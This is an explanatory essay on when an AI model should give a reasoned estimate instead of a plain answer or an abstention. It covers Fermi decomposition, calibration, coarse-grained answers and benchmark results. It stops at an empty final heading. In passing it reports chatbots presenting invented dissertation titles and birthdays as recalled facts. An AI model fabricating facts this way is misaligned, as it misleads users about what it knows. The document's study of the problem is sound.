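# When an AI assistant should give a reasoned estimate instead of a plain answer or "I don't know"

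## Quantities that are known, estimable or out of reach

Some of the numbers people ask an AI assistant for appear in reference works, so the assistant can recall them or look them up. Others appear nowhere, but anyone with general knowledge could work them out roughly. For example, the organiser of a one-day conference with 300 registered attendees might want to know how many cups of coffee they will drink. *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?* (Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a similar question about a yearly research conference on language processing. It presents a collection of about a thousand "Fermi problems", named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. These are questions that people can only answer approximately, because an exact calculation is impractical or impossible.

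An assistant could give the organiser any of these replies:

- "540 cups." This is a plain answer: a single figure or fact, with no range and no sign that the assistant estimated it.
- "I don't know how much coffee they will drink." This is an abstention, a reply that declines to give any value.
- "About 500 cups, and very probably between 300 and 800, if around 250 people turn up and each drinks about two cups." This is a reasoned estimate: an approximate value or range, given with the reasoning and assumptions behind it.

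The figure of 540 may well be closer to the truth than 500, but the organiser can't tell, because it could come from a caterer's records, from a calculation or have no basis at all. The abstention is honest but gives her no new information. With the reasoned estimate, she can lower the assumed two cups per head and recompute if she knows that the venue charges for every cup after the first. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well language models estimate statistics, points to another weakness of single figures, which is that they show how close a model came but not whether its uncertainty was appropriate.

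### The vocabulary of ranges

"Very probably between 300 and 800" stays vague until someone attaches a probability to it. Six terms make it exact.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How strongly the evidence supports a claim, from 0% (impossible) to 100% (certain) | 5% that the attendees drink more than 800 cups |
| Quantile | The value that the quantity stays below with a given probability | The 95% quantile is 800 cups |
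| Range | A lower and an upper bound meant to contain the true value | 300 to 800 cups |
| Stated level | The probability attached to a range | 90% for 300 to 800 cups |
| Coverage | The share of ranges that turn out to contain the true value | 72 of 100 ranges contain it: 72% |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and how often things prove true | Good if 90 of 100 ranges at the 90% level contain the true value |

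X is the unknown total and q(p) is its quantile at probability p, so P(X ≤ q(p)) = p. A 90% range with a 5% chance of a miss on each side runs from q(0.05) to q(0.95), here from 300 to 800. The median, q(0.5), is 500, and it need not be halfway between the bounds.

Calibration applies only to a long run of statements. If people at the conference drink 900 cups, the range has missed, but even a perfectly calibrated source of 90% ranges misses one time in ten. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains calibration with the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, the share of ranges that contain the true value, called coverage, should equal the stated level. A source whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 72% of the time is overconfident.

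### Four conditions

A quantity is estimable, for a given asker and a given answerer, when four conditions hold:

1. The question is well defined.
2. The answerer has parts or comparable cases to reason from.
3. The resulting range is narrower than what the asker already believes.
4. Being roughly right has some value.

Few questions are perfectly defined. "Cups of coffee" leaves open the size of the cup and whether decaffeinated coffee counts. An assistant can usually pick the likeliest reading and state it. OpenAI (2025) recommended this in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In one example, a user who asks about colleges in "Rochester" should get an answer for Rochester, New York, with a note that the user may have meant another city. Whether this is enough depends on how much the answer varies between readings. A larger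 cup might change the total by a third, but a missing headcount could change it a hundredfold, so the assistant has to ask for it.

The best-known way to reason toward an estimate is to split the quantity into parts. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) includes prompts for two other methods. In the first, the model names a quantity of the same kind whose size it is confident about and then applies a ratio. If last year's event had 200 registrants who drank 350 cups, this year's 300 should drink about 525. In the second, the model picks one value that is certainly too low and one that is certainly too high, then reports their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. The low value here is 150 cups, because at least 150 people will surely come and drink a cup each, and the high value is 1,500, because 300 people will surely not average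 five. The geometric mean is about 474.

Some facts cannot be worked out by reasoning from other facts. Kalai and Nachum's group call them arbitrary facts and model them as answers drawn at random, independently for each question, so knowing a million of them doesn't help with the next. Birthdays are close to this. The group proved that a calibrated base model (one trained only to predict text) must get such facts wrong at a rate roughly equal to the share that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

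Most of the quantities in the OPENESTIMATE test fall between the well documented and the arbitrary. Renda and colleagues took public datasets on health, company funding and salaries and filtered them by randomly chosen traits. One result is the mean weight of American adults over 40 who have diabetes and high cholesterol and take medication for depression. Probably nobody has published that figure, but a model that has learned how weight varies with age and diabetes can still come close to it.

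Whether a range is narrower than the asker's own beliefs depends on who is asking. A first-time organiser might think anything from 100 to 2,000 cups possible, so a range of 300 to 800 would narrow it down for her, but a caterer who has served ten such conferences may already expect 450 to 600. Renda and colleagues made a similar comparison between the central estimates of o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, and estimates from small samples of the real data. On the health statistics, the model was closer than a sample of five people in 74% of cases, but closer than a sample of thirty in only 38%. On salaries the shares were 37% and 9%, so in both areas someone with thirty data points could usually make a better estimate than that model did.

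The same experiment suggests that the condition, read literally, is a little too strict. When the researchers combined the model's estimate with the thirty salary samples, the result was better than the samples alone in about 70% of cases. For health, combining them made no difference. So a range wider than the asker's own can still improve hers if she combines the two properly. Few people will do that arithmetic, so the condition is still a useful working rule. It also excludes replies that are calibrated but useless, such as "between zero and a million cups" or Kalai and colleagues' example, "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

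How precise an estimate needs to be depends on its use. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) tests models on Science Olympiad questions whose answer key contains only powers of ten, since the order of magnitude matters more than the exact value for such questions. Under that key, 500 cups and 900 cups are the same answer. That would be too rough for someone ordering coffee, though she would hardly care about the difference between 500 and 540. Kalyan and colleagues mention estimating the number of portable toilets for a gathering of a million people and the size of a household's emergency fund. In both cases, the asker can round up to allow for error.

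### Hard cases

If an assistant half remembers that a town has forty-something thousand inhabitants, "between 40,000 and 50,000, as far as I recall" is a good reply, though a search would be better if the assistant can run one. In an example about the population of Paraguay, OpenAI's Spec rejected a reply that gave the 2022 census count, 6,109,644, as the current population, and approved one that gave "approximately 6,972,807" after a web search. The two figures differ by 14%, so the last five digits of either are noise, and "six to seven million" would have covered both. The approved reply also fits poorly with the Spec's advice to use round numbers for uncertain quantities.

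An assistant that knows nothing about a stranger cannot usefully estimate their bank balance, even though the balance is a well-defined amount, a rough figure could be useful to somebody, and statistics on savings by age and country supply comparable cases. Balances run from overdrafts to millions, so the assistant can offer only the range for the whole population, which the asker could have guessed. The median balance of people in their forties, by contrast, can be estimated. Even when the assistant knows enough about the person to narrow the range, privacy may be a reason not to answer.

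Phone numbers are made of digits, but they aren't quantities, and an assistant can't usefully estimate them. There is almost no pattern to reason from beyond the area code, and a caller who gets one digit wrong reaches somebody else, so a near miss is useless. Court citations have the same two problems, because their volume and page numbers act as an address. A made-up citation can look flawless and still lead to a different case or to none.

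A single question can involve both details that a model can estimate and details that are out of reach. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three invented titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. The correct year was 2001. A model that had not stored the title had no way to work it out, but "probably the early 2000s" would have been a fair estimate of the year.

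The hardest case is a child's dose of medicine. If the child's weight and the strength of the product are given, the question is well defined. Dosing rules provide material to reason from, and a worried parent may have no idea of the answer. But a roughly right answer isn't accurate enough, since a dose that is wrong by a factor of two can do harm. The parent also has little reason to settle for an estimate when the label or a pharmacist can provide an exact rule. Parents often leave out the weight or the strength, and then the question is not well defined either. The nearest example in OpenAI's Spec is a user who sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The Spec rejected both the guess that it looked like ibuprofen and a flat "I can't answer that", and approved a reply that asked for the name of the medicine.

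Finally, suppose the organiser asks how many cups the attendees will drink on the second day of a one-day conference. No such quantity exists, however the question is read. The grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) allow a model to respond to a false premise by declining, questioning the premise, or correcting it and answering the corrected question. An assistant could correct the premise here by saying, "The programme shows only one day; for that day I would expect about 500 cups." OpenAI also revised its guidance on false or unsupported premises in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

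An openly hypothetical premise causes no such trouble, because nobody takes it as fact and the answer follows from it. In one problem from the collection by Kalyan and colleagues, the earth and the moon are at opposite ends of a school oval, and the task is to find the distance to the sun on the same scale. The sun is about 390 times as far away as the moon, so if the oval were 150 metres long, the sun would be nearly 60 kilometres away.

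Most existing tests of abstention have no category for quantities that can be estimated. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a large collection of questions that models should decline, names six situations that call for abstention: an unknown answer, a false premise, stale information, a subjective question, missing context and unclear intent. It defines an unknown answer as one without a documented, commonly agreed value. Read literally, that definition covers the coffee question. The stale information category covers many population figures, which an assistant could project forward from the last count it knows. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which used the collection to test a model trained to abstain, notes that the collection has only two classes, answerable and unanswerable. Kalai and colleagues concede a similar gap in their own theory, calling its division of replies into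 correct, incorrect and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy".

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) raises a different objection, that such schemes sort questions once for all models, when it would be more useful to learn why a particular model cannot answer. This objection also applies to estimates, because models differ in what they can reason from, and how much a range helps depends on what the asker already knew. A town's population may be a known fact for an assistant with web access but only estimable for the same assistant offline.

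### Estimates and fabricated facts

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each reply was a guess presented as a recalled fact, and it would have been a fabrication rather than an estimate even if the date had been right. Likewise, if an assistant answers "540 cups" with no record or calculation behind it, the answer is a fabrication even if the caterer later counts exactly 540.

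A reply that gives an estimate shows the grounds for it. The organiser can test those grounds without knowing the true total, by changing an input and seeing how the result changes. At two cups each, 250 people need 500 cups and 200 people need 400. The date 15 June wasn't worked out from inputs like these, so there is nothing to change that would make it 16 June.

Hedging a guess does not give it a basis. OpenAI's Spec illustrated this with MD5 hashes, which are 32-character codes that a computer calculates from text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so an assistant may recall it. For "gremlin", the Spec said the assistant should admit that it was unsure and recommend a tool that computes hashes. It counted "I believe it's" followed by an incorrect hash as a violation, though a less serious one than stating the same hash without a hedge.

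Too much precision can turn a sound estimate into a false claim of knowledge. Under the Spec, an assistant asked how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age could say "over 100" or "100-150", but not "127", which is within the approved range but looks like an exact count. Kalai and colleagues draw the same contrast between "September 30" and "Sometime in autumn".

The Spec also told assistants not to quantify their uncertainty with percentages or confidence intervals unless a user or developer asked for them. That keeps conversation natural, but a range such as "100-150" with no stated confidence level doesn't show how often such ranges should contain the true value, so nobody can check whether the assistant is calibrated. OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since October 2025. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values and introduced the change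 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the reorganised Spec with the old one and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

### Existing facts and future events

Before the conference, the answer to the coffee question depends partly on things that have not happened yet. Afterwards, the total is fixed, and any remaining uncertainty comes from what the answerer doesn't know. Statisticians call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic and uncertainty from chance aleatoric.

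Even before the event, random variation in who turns up accounts for little of the range. Suppose the organiser knew that each of the 300 registrants would come with probability 5/6, independently of the others, and that each attendee would drink exactly two cups. Attendance would average 250, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 5/6 × 1/6), or about 6.5 people, and a 90% range for the coffee would run from about 480 to 520 cups. The range of 300 to 800 is more than ten times as wide, mostly because the organiser knows neither the attendance rate nor the cups per head. Records from earlier conferences would reduce her uncertainty about both, but she cannot look up today whether a rail strike will keep a hundred people at home at once.

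Ranges, stated confidence levels and calibration work the same way for future events and existing facts, but the useful advice differs. For a future event, the assistant can say which developments would change the estimate and when the organiser should ask again. For an existing fact, it should say where the true value can probably be found. For example, the caterer's invoice probably shows how many people attended last year's conference, so "Nobody can know that" would be a false reply to a question about attendance.

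## Building an estimate from parts and stated assumptions

The earlier figure of about 500 cups came from two guesses, 250 people present and two cups each. The second is hard to judge because it averages people who drink four cups with people who only drink tea. The Fermi method handles a quantity like this by splitting it again. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, compared earlier descriptions of the method and found two steps common to them. The estimator first breaks the quantity into simpler parts, then roughly estimates each part and combines the results.

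If a part is still too hard to estimate, the estimator can split it further. Kalyan and colleagues give the example of how many dump trucks it would take to empty Mount Everest. The answer depends on the volume of a truck and the volume of the mountain, and treating the mountain as a cone gives a reasonable estimate of its volume.

### The coffee calculation

One workable split for the conference is:

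total cups = people present × share who drink coffee × cups per coffee drinker

The units on the right reduce to cups, which is a quick check that no factor is upside down. A model that Kalyan and colleagues trained made that mistake when it estimated the number of punctuation marks in a book by dividing the number of sentences by the punctuation rate instead of multiplying.

Next, the assistant gives each factor a 90% range. Since 300 people registered and some are sure to stay away, 240 to 300 is a reasonable range for attendance. The other two ranges are guesses from general knowledge.

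| Factor | 90% range | Geometric midpoint | Half-width on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| People present | 240 to 300 | 268 | 0.048 |
| Share who drink coffee | 50% to 80% | 63% | 0.102 |
| Cups per coffee drinker | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 | 0.151 |

The geometric midpoint of a range is the geometric mean of its two ends. It suits factors that multiply because it is the same ratio away from both ends. For the range 1.5 to 3, the midpoint is 2.12, which is 1.41 times 1.5, and 3 is 1.41 times 2.12. Multiplying the three midpoints gives 360 cups.

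That is 28% below the earlier figure, with no new information about the conference. The new split implies about 1.3 cups per person present, while the old one assumed two. The choice of factors can therefore change an estimate substantially, and the ranges on the factors do not include this source of error.

### Combining the ranges

Multiplying the three low ends gives 240 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 180 cups, and multiplying the three high ends gives 300 × 0.8 × 3 = 720. If the errors are independent, 180 to 720 is too wide to be the 90% range for the total. Each factor has a 5% chance of falling below its low end, so the chance that all three do is only 1 in 8,000. A low value in one factor usually occurs with an ordinary or high value in another, so the errors partly cancel.

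Logarithms show how much they cancel. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and when independent errors add, their variances add too. The half-width h of a range on the log scale is half of log₁₀(high/low). If the errors are roughly normal on that scale, each half-width is the same multiple (1.645) of its standard deviation, so half-widths combine in the same way as standard deviations:

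H = √(h₁² + h₂² + h₃²) = √(0.048² + 0.102² + 0.151²) ≈ 0.188

Since 10 to the power 0.188 is about 1.54, the 90% range runs from 360/1.54 to 360 × 1.54, or about 230 to 550 cups. On the same assumptions, a range of 180 to 720 cups would contain the true total about 99% of the time.

The normal distribution is only an approximation here, since attendance can hardly exceed the 300 people who registered. An assistant that can run code can avoid it by drawing several thousand random values for each factor and multiplying them.

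Measured by the squares, 64% of the uncertainty comes from cups per drinker, 29% from the share of drinkers and 7% from attendance.

Estimating the answer a second way is a useful check. For example, scaling up last year's consumption gave about 525 cups, close to the top of the range. So one of the factors is probably too low, most likely one of the last two.

### Errors that the factors share

The narrower range assumes the factors are independent, and the coffee factors may not be. If the attendees are software developers after a late night, more of them will drink coffee, and those who do will drink more of it. An assistant that assumed an ordinary crowd would underestimate both factors.

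The general formula adds a term for each pair of factors, where r is the correlation between their errors:

H² = h₁² + h₂² + h₃² + 2(r₁₂h₁h₂ + r₁₃h₁h₃ + r₂₃h₂h₃)

If the errors in the last two factors are perfectly correlated and attendance stays independent, the range widens to about 200 to 650. If all three are perfectly correlated, the range returns to 180 to 720 and the gain is lost. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives a simpler example, in which two factors that are each 20% too high make the product 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). If one were 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the errors would nearly cancel.

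One answerer supplies all the factors, so their errors are likely to be partly shared. Asking the same answerer again does not remove the shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested this with 15 open-weight models. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had scattered around the true value. Most of a model's error on a question was the same in every answer it gave. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, so agreement between two assistants is weaker evidence than it looks.

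### When splitting helps people

Psychologists and forecasting researchers tested decomposition on people decades before anyone tried it on language models. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 students problems with known answers. About half the students estimated the total directly, while the others answered smaller questions from which the researchers calculated a total. The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so an estimate that is half or double the true value has an error ratio of 2.

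When one group of students estimated how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969 (1.8 billion), the median direct answer was off by a factor of 103, and the median answer built from parts was off by a factor of 2.1. In two other groups, the error fell from a factor of 18.0 to 7.4 and from 9.0 to 5.7. Estimating from parts did worse in only one of 13 comparisons. It made almost no difference for the number of American families, which the students could already estimate to within about 40%.

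The researchers had chosen the parts themselves, picking ones that people know something about. When 11 students had to split two problems into parts on their own, they did worse on both than 11 students who were given the parts, though with such small groups the difference could be chance. An assistant also has to find the parts on its own.

MacGregor and Armstrong found that splitting an estimate into parts helps in fewer cases than the 1975 results suggested. They tested ten problems with 280 people, and the table shows the average error ratio for each method.

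| Quantity (United States unless stated) | True value | Direct | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area, square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
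| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown per year, worldwide | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting improved five of the six estimates in the millions or above and worsened three of the four smaller ones. For the question about Argentine immigrants, people disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so multiplying the parts only added error. Even the median answer for the population of the United States, which the researchers had expected people to know, was off by a factor of about two.

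Very large numbers are hard to judge directly, which is probably why splitting helps most there. MacGregor and Armstrong admit to an example of their own. The 1975 paper originally gave the number of postcards sent to a radio contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and other researchers repeated the misprint without questioning it.

They advise splitting a quantity only if it is both large and very uncertain, and if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review of such methods, sets the same condition for the parts and recommends trying several splits and reconciling the results. A few hundred cups of coffee is not a large number in this sense. A caterer who has catered ten conferences should probably estimate the total directly, since making three separate guesses could make her answer worse.

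Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found more encouraging results with general-knowledge questions, such as how many steps there are inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk (206). In one experiment, 60 groups of four discussed the questions in a chatroom. The researchers told half the groups to split the problem into parts, and the other half to share their first guesses and combine them. The groups that split the problem were more accurate, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

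In another experiment, 80 people applied the method alone. Their error fell by 0.28 standard deviations on questions where they used it, compared with 0.06 on questions they just answered a second time. Nobody in the experiment thought a question through alone without the method, so some of the gain may come from the extra thought. People who applied the method in groups improved more, by 0.69 standard deviations.

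Splitting a question into parts does not eliminate overconfidence. In MacGregor and Armstrong's experiments, people who did this expected 33% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 9% were. For direct answers, the figures were 39% and 11%.

### Assumptions that the asker can use

Splitting an estimate into parts lets the asker see and correct them, even when it doesn't change the accuracy. Sentinel (2026), a project that tests language models on Fermi questions, published a case where this would have mattered. It asked what fraction of the Grand Canyon a year's worth of the world's concrete would fill. Sentinel's own calculation divides 4,000 to 4,200 billion kilograms of cement by 300 to 400 kilograms of cement per cubic metre of concrete, then by the canyon's official volume, which gives about 0.28%.

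The model's central estimate was about 0.05%, six times too low. Its volume for the canyon was within about 10% of the official one, but it assumed 2.5 to 7 billion tonnes of concrete a year, when Sentinel's figures imply about 28 billion. The model had apparently confused the tonnage of cement with that of concrete, and cement is only about a seventh of concrete by weight. Because the model stated its assumptions instead of replying only "about 0.05%", a civil engineer could spot this mistake, replace the one figure and keep the rest.

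A stated assumption is useful when it has three properties:

- Changing it within reason moves the result.
- The asker can check it or replace it with something better.
- The reply gives the size of its effect.

A reply to the organiser could be: "I estimate about 360 cups, with a 90% range of 230 to 550. I assumed that about 270 people come, just under two thirds of them drink coffee, and each coffee drinker has about two cups. If coffee is available all day and not only in the breaks, I'd expect three cups each, or about 510 in total." She knows the schedule, so she can tell which estimate applies without redoing the calculation.

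A caveat such as "Actual consumption may vary depending on a number of factors" doesn't help someone ordering coffee for a conference. It applies to any estimate, whether the range is 350 to 370 or 10 to 10,000, and it names nothing she could look up. "Assuming typical attendees" sounds more specific but has the same fault, because she can't tell what the assistant considers typical. The assumption that the conference will go ahead is easy to check but not useful to state, because she wouldn't be ordering coffee if she didn't already expect that.

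It also helps to mark which inputs are facts and which are guesses. The 300 registrations came from the organiser, while the share of coffee drinkers is the assistant's guess. QURI, a research group that builds estimation tools, included this distinction in the grading instructions for a 2025 Fermi estimation competition. The instructions also covered whether reasonable changes to the assumptions would alter the conclusion. QURI also warned that its own AI tool for writing such estimates tends toward overconfidence and may miss crucial factors. One prompt in the experiments with small models requires the model to mark each quantity as known or as bounded by a low and a high value that it can defend. If it can do neither, it must rebuild the estimate without that quantity.

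All this presupposes that the listed assumptions really produced the number, which a tester can check by changing one and asking again.

### Asking instead of assuming

When a basic input such as the headcount is missing, no single estimate would be useful, so the assistant has to ask for it. In the meantime, it can give the organiser a rate, such as "about 1.2 cups for each person registered", which she can multiply by the headcount.

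In less extreme cases, an assistant can give its estimate and ask a question in the same reply. It can use the half-widths to choose the question. If the organiser knew the exact attendance, the range of 230 to 550 would barely change, because attendance contributes little to its width. If she knew the cups per drinker, the range would shrink to about 280 to 470. She won't know that number exactly, but she does know how often the venue will serve coffee, which helps narrow it down. Asking her what share of the attendees drink coffee makes less sense, because she would have to guess, as the assistant did, unless the registration form included the question.

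The consequences of a wrong guess matter too. Someone idly curious about the coffee would rather have a number at once than answer questions about the schedule, but an organiser about to sign a contract for a fixed quantity has good reason to spend another minute answering them.

### How accurate models' estimates are

REALFP, the collection of real-world problems that Kalyan and colleagues published in 2021, has become the usual test of models' Fermi estimates. It contains 928 questions, 558 of them reserved for testing. The score depends on how many powers of ten separate the estimate from the reference answer:

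score = max(0, 1 − |log₁₀(estimate / reference)| / 3)

An exact match scores 1. An answer that is ten times too high or too low scores 0.67, one that is off by a factor of 100 scores 0.33, and one that is off by a factor of 1,000 scores 0. If people at the conference actually drank 500 cups, the estimate of 360 would score 0.95. The score therefore measures whether a model's answer is roughly the right size, and it changes little for errors that would matter a great deal to a caterer.

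Early results were poor. T5, a Google language model that the researchers trained further on such problems, scored at most 0.13 when it saw only the question, lower than the 0.22 scored by answering 1,000 every time.

Later researchers reran the test with stronger models. *Navigating the Fermi Multiverse* (Rahgouy, Babaei Giglou and colleagues, 2023) required the model to write its solution as a small program. *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task* (Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues, 2025) and Sentinel's *REALFP* (May 2026), the newest rerun with a large model, asked for an answer without requiring a program.

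| Rerun | Model | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Kalyan and colleagues, 2021 | T5 with further training | 0.13 |
| Rahgouy and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, five worked examples | 0.23 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, best prompt | 0.42 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo, best prompt | 0.50 |
| Sentinel, 2026 | A frontier model, not named | 0.61 |

The two results for GPT-3.5 show how much the format matters. Only 58% of the programs it wrote in 2023 ran, and the rest scored zero.

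The median score in Sentinel's run was 0.74, equivalent to an error of about a factor of six. The model did best on quantities between 1 and 1,000, with a mean score of 0.67, and worst on quantities below 1, with a mean of 0.39. The number of steps in the reference solution made almost no difference. The mean was 0.61 for questions with one or two steps and 0.60 for those with five or more, so long chains of factors do not seem to be the main cause of the model's errors. This was a single run of one unnamed model, so it is weak evidence about how well today's best assistants estimate.

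Unclear questions appear to lower accuracy, which is another reason to ask for clarification when the wording leaves a lot open. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 separate the clear, concise questions from the rest. With the most detailed prompts, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 on the clear questions and 0.35 on the others. The paper reports a similar gap for GPT-4 and Llama 3, but those figures are inconsistent. Both models' scores on the unclear questions nearly equal their scores on the whole test, which is impossible if they did better on the clear ones.

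The most recent rerun, from November 2026, tested 15 small open-weight models. Depending on the model, they came within a factor of about three of the reference answer on 12% to 34% of the questions and missed by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63%. All of the models skewed their estimates toward roughly a million. On average they overestimated quantities below that, so a model of this kind would be more likely to order too much coffee than too little. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning and tested no frontier model, so these results are weak evidence about the best assistants.

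The same experiments had mixed results on whether splitting an estimate into parts helps models. When the models only listed the factors and a calculator multiplied them, the share of answers that missed by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Faulty arithmetic was evidently not the main problem, since poorly chosen factors can multiply to something further off than a single intuitive guess. Giving each model in a team a different estimation method lowered the error by 4.6%, but given the number of comparisons, this could be chance. Most of the prompts also told the models to write the final number before the reasoning, so those results are a poor test of working out an estimate step by step.

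### Faults in the reference answers

A good estimate can get a low score on REALFP. Kalyan and colleagues warned that the dataset's supporting facts are not always accurate and that each solution is only one possible approach. For example, the reference answer for how much water a school uses in a week is 65,016 litres, which assumes 516 pupils using 18 litres a day each. An estimate that used 1,000 pupils instead would lose a tenth of a point only because it assumed a larger school.

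Other reference answers are wrong. One question asks how densely populated the earth would be if everyone who ever lived came back to life. Its solution, which Rahgouy and colleagues reproduce, multiplies today's 55 million deaths a year by 120,000 years of human life to get 6.6 trillion dead. Demographers estimate that only around 100 billion people have ever been born, because the population was tiny for most of that time. A model that used the demographers' figure would score about 0.4.

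*Shared Item-Level Error* audits for wrong reference answers by flagging questions where the models roughly agreed with one another but differed from the reference by a factor of 30 or more. The audit flagged 29 of 529 questions. The researchers could independently check the values for four of these, and the models were right each time. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the median error only from a factor of about 72 to about 61, so faulty references explain a small part of the small models' errors. The audit cannot detect a wrong reference when the models disagree with one another or make the same mistake as the person who wrote the solution.

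## Giving a coarser answer when details are uncertain

A date of birth can't be split into factors like a coffee total, but a model may still get part of it right. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when the economist Mark Bils was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. Bils was born on 1 December 1958, so these answers had the wrong day and month but the right year. A model whose answers agree only on the year can truthfully reply "1958".

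Grain size is how fine or coarse an answer is. "1 December 1958", "1958" and "the 1950s" answer the same question at three grain sizes. A coarse answer is a range with customary bounds. For example, "1958" covers 1 January to 31 December. A coarser answer is more likely to be true but less informative.

### How people choose a grain size

Psychologists studied this trade-off in people long before anyone applied it to language models. In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) proposed that people give the most precise answer that is likely enough to be right. A witness who can't place an accident at exactly 5:17 considers a five-minute interval, then a fifteen-minute one, and stops when she is, say, 90% sure. This is called satisficing, or accepting the first option that is good enough. The rival theory was that people weigh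 the probability and the value of each possible answer and choose the best combination.

To test this, the researchers asked students at the University of Haifa 40 general-knowledge questions. The students answered each one twice, once with a narrow interval and once with an interval about five times as wide. For the year the Berlin Wall fell, the intervals were two years and ten years. They then chose which answer they would give as an expert witness before a government committee.

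In the first experiment, 40 students chose the narrow answer over the wide one 41% of the time. Overall, their narrow answers were right 32% of the time and their wide ones 75%, while the answers they chose were right 59% of the time. They chose with some skill, since the narrow answers they kept were right half the time and the ones they rejected would have been right only 21% of the time.

In the second experiment, 32 other students also stated how confident they were in each answer. Their confidence in the narrow answer alone predicted 81% of their choices, and adding their confidence in the wide answer did not significantly improve the prediction, which fits the satisficing rule. But the students were overconfident, rating their narrow answers 45% likely to be right when only 28% were. Even when they were completely certain of a narrow answer, it was right only 69% of the time. Someone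 who tries to give the narrowest answer they are 90% sure of will therefore often give one that is too narrow.

In the third experiment, students won or lost money on their answers. A wrong answer cost one shekel, a correct wide answer earned one, and a correct narrow answer earned two on half the questions and five on the rest. When the reward was five shekels instead of two, the share of narrow answers rose from 19% to 29%, and the confidence students required before giving one fell from about 74% to 58%. A rule that gives the narrow answer whenever confidence in it passes a single cut-off matched about 90% of their choices, compared with 76% for a rule that compares the two answers.

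The students' cut-offs were stricter than the payoffs justified. If the narrow answer has probability p of being right and earns five shekels, its expected value is 5p − (1 − p) = 6p − 1. A wide answer with probability q of being right has an expected value of 2q − 1. The narrow answer is therefore better when p is more than a third of q, so students never needed more than 33% confidence to choose it. When the narrow answer earned two shekels, they never needed more than 67%. The extra caution may have partly offset the students' overconfidence. They earned 14.6 shekels on average, more than they would have by always giving the wide answer (9.3) or the narrow one (3.5).

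### Marking answers at several levels

Most tests of factual knowledge would mark "1958" wrong if the answer key had only the full date. Yona's group introduced GRANOLA (short for "granularity of labels"), an answer key that lists correct answers from fine to coarse. For the location of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, the list could be the Barbican Centre, London and the UK.

An answer then gets two scores. Its accuracy is 1 if it matches anything on the list and 0 otherwise. Its informativeness depends on the position i of the match:

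informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1))

The score is 0 if nothing matches. The constant λ sets how quickly coarser answers lose value. With λ = 0.5, the Barbican Centre scores 1, London 0.61 and the UK 0.37. If only accuracy were scored, a model could do well by always answering "the UK".

To produce coarser answers, the group also proposed having the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness. They then use a second prompt to get the most specific answer consistent with all of the responses, or "I don't know" if the responses have nothing meaningful in common. For example, the three dates for Bils become "1958".

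The researchers tested this on 12,452 questions with PaLM 2-M, a Google model. Merging the answers reduced the share of errors from 50% to roughly 36%. Instructing the model to admit when it did not know reduced errors about as much, but the model then abstained on about 20% of the questions, compared with 7% for merging. Merging also produced more answers that were coarse but correct (20% against 5%). The benefit was especially clear for obscure subjects. The larger PaLM 2-L gave far fewer exact answers about these than about well-known subjects, but the share of its answers that were correct at any level of detail fell much less.

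### Training a model to stop at the right level

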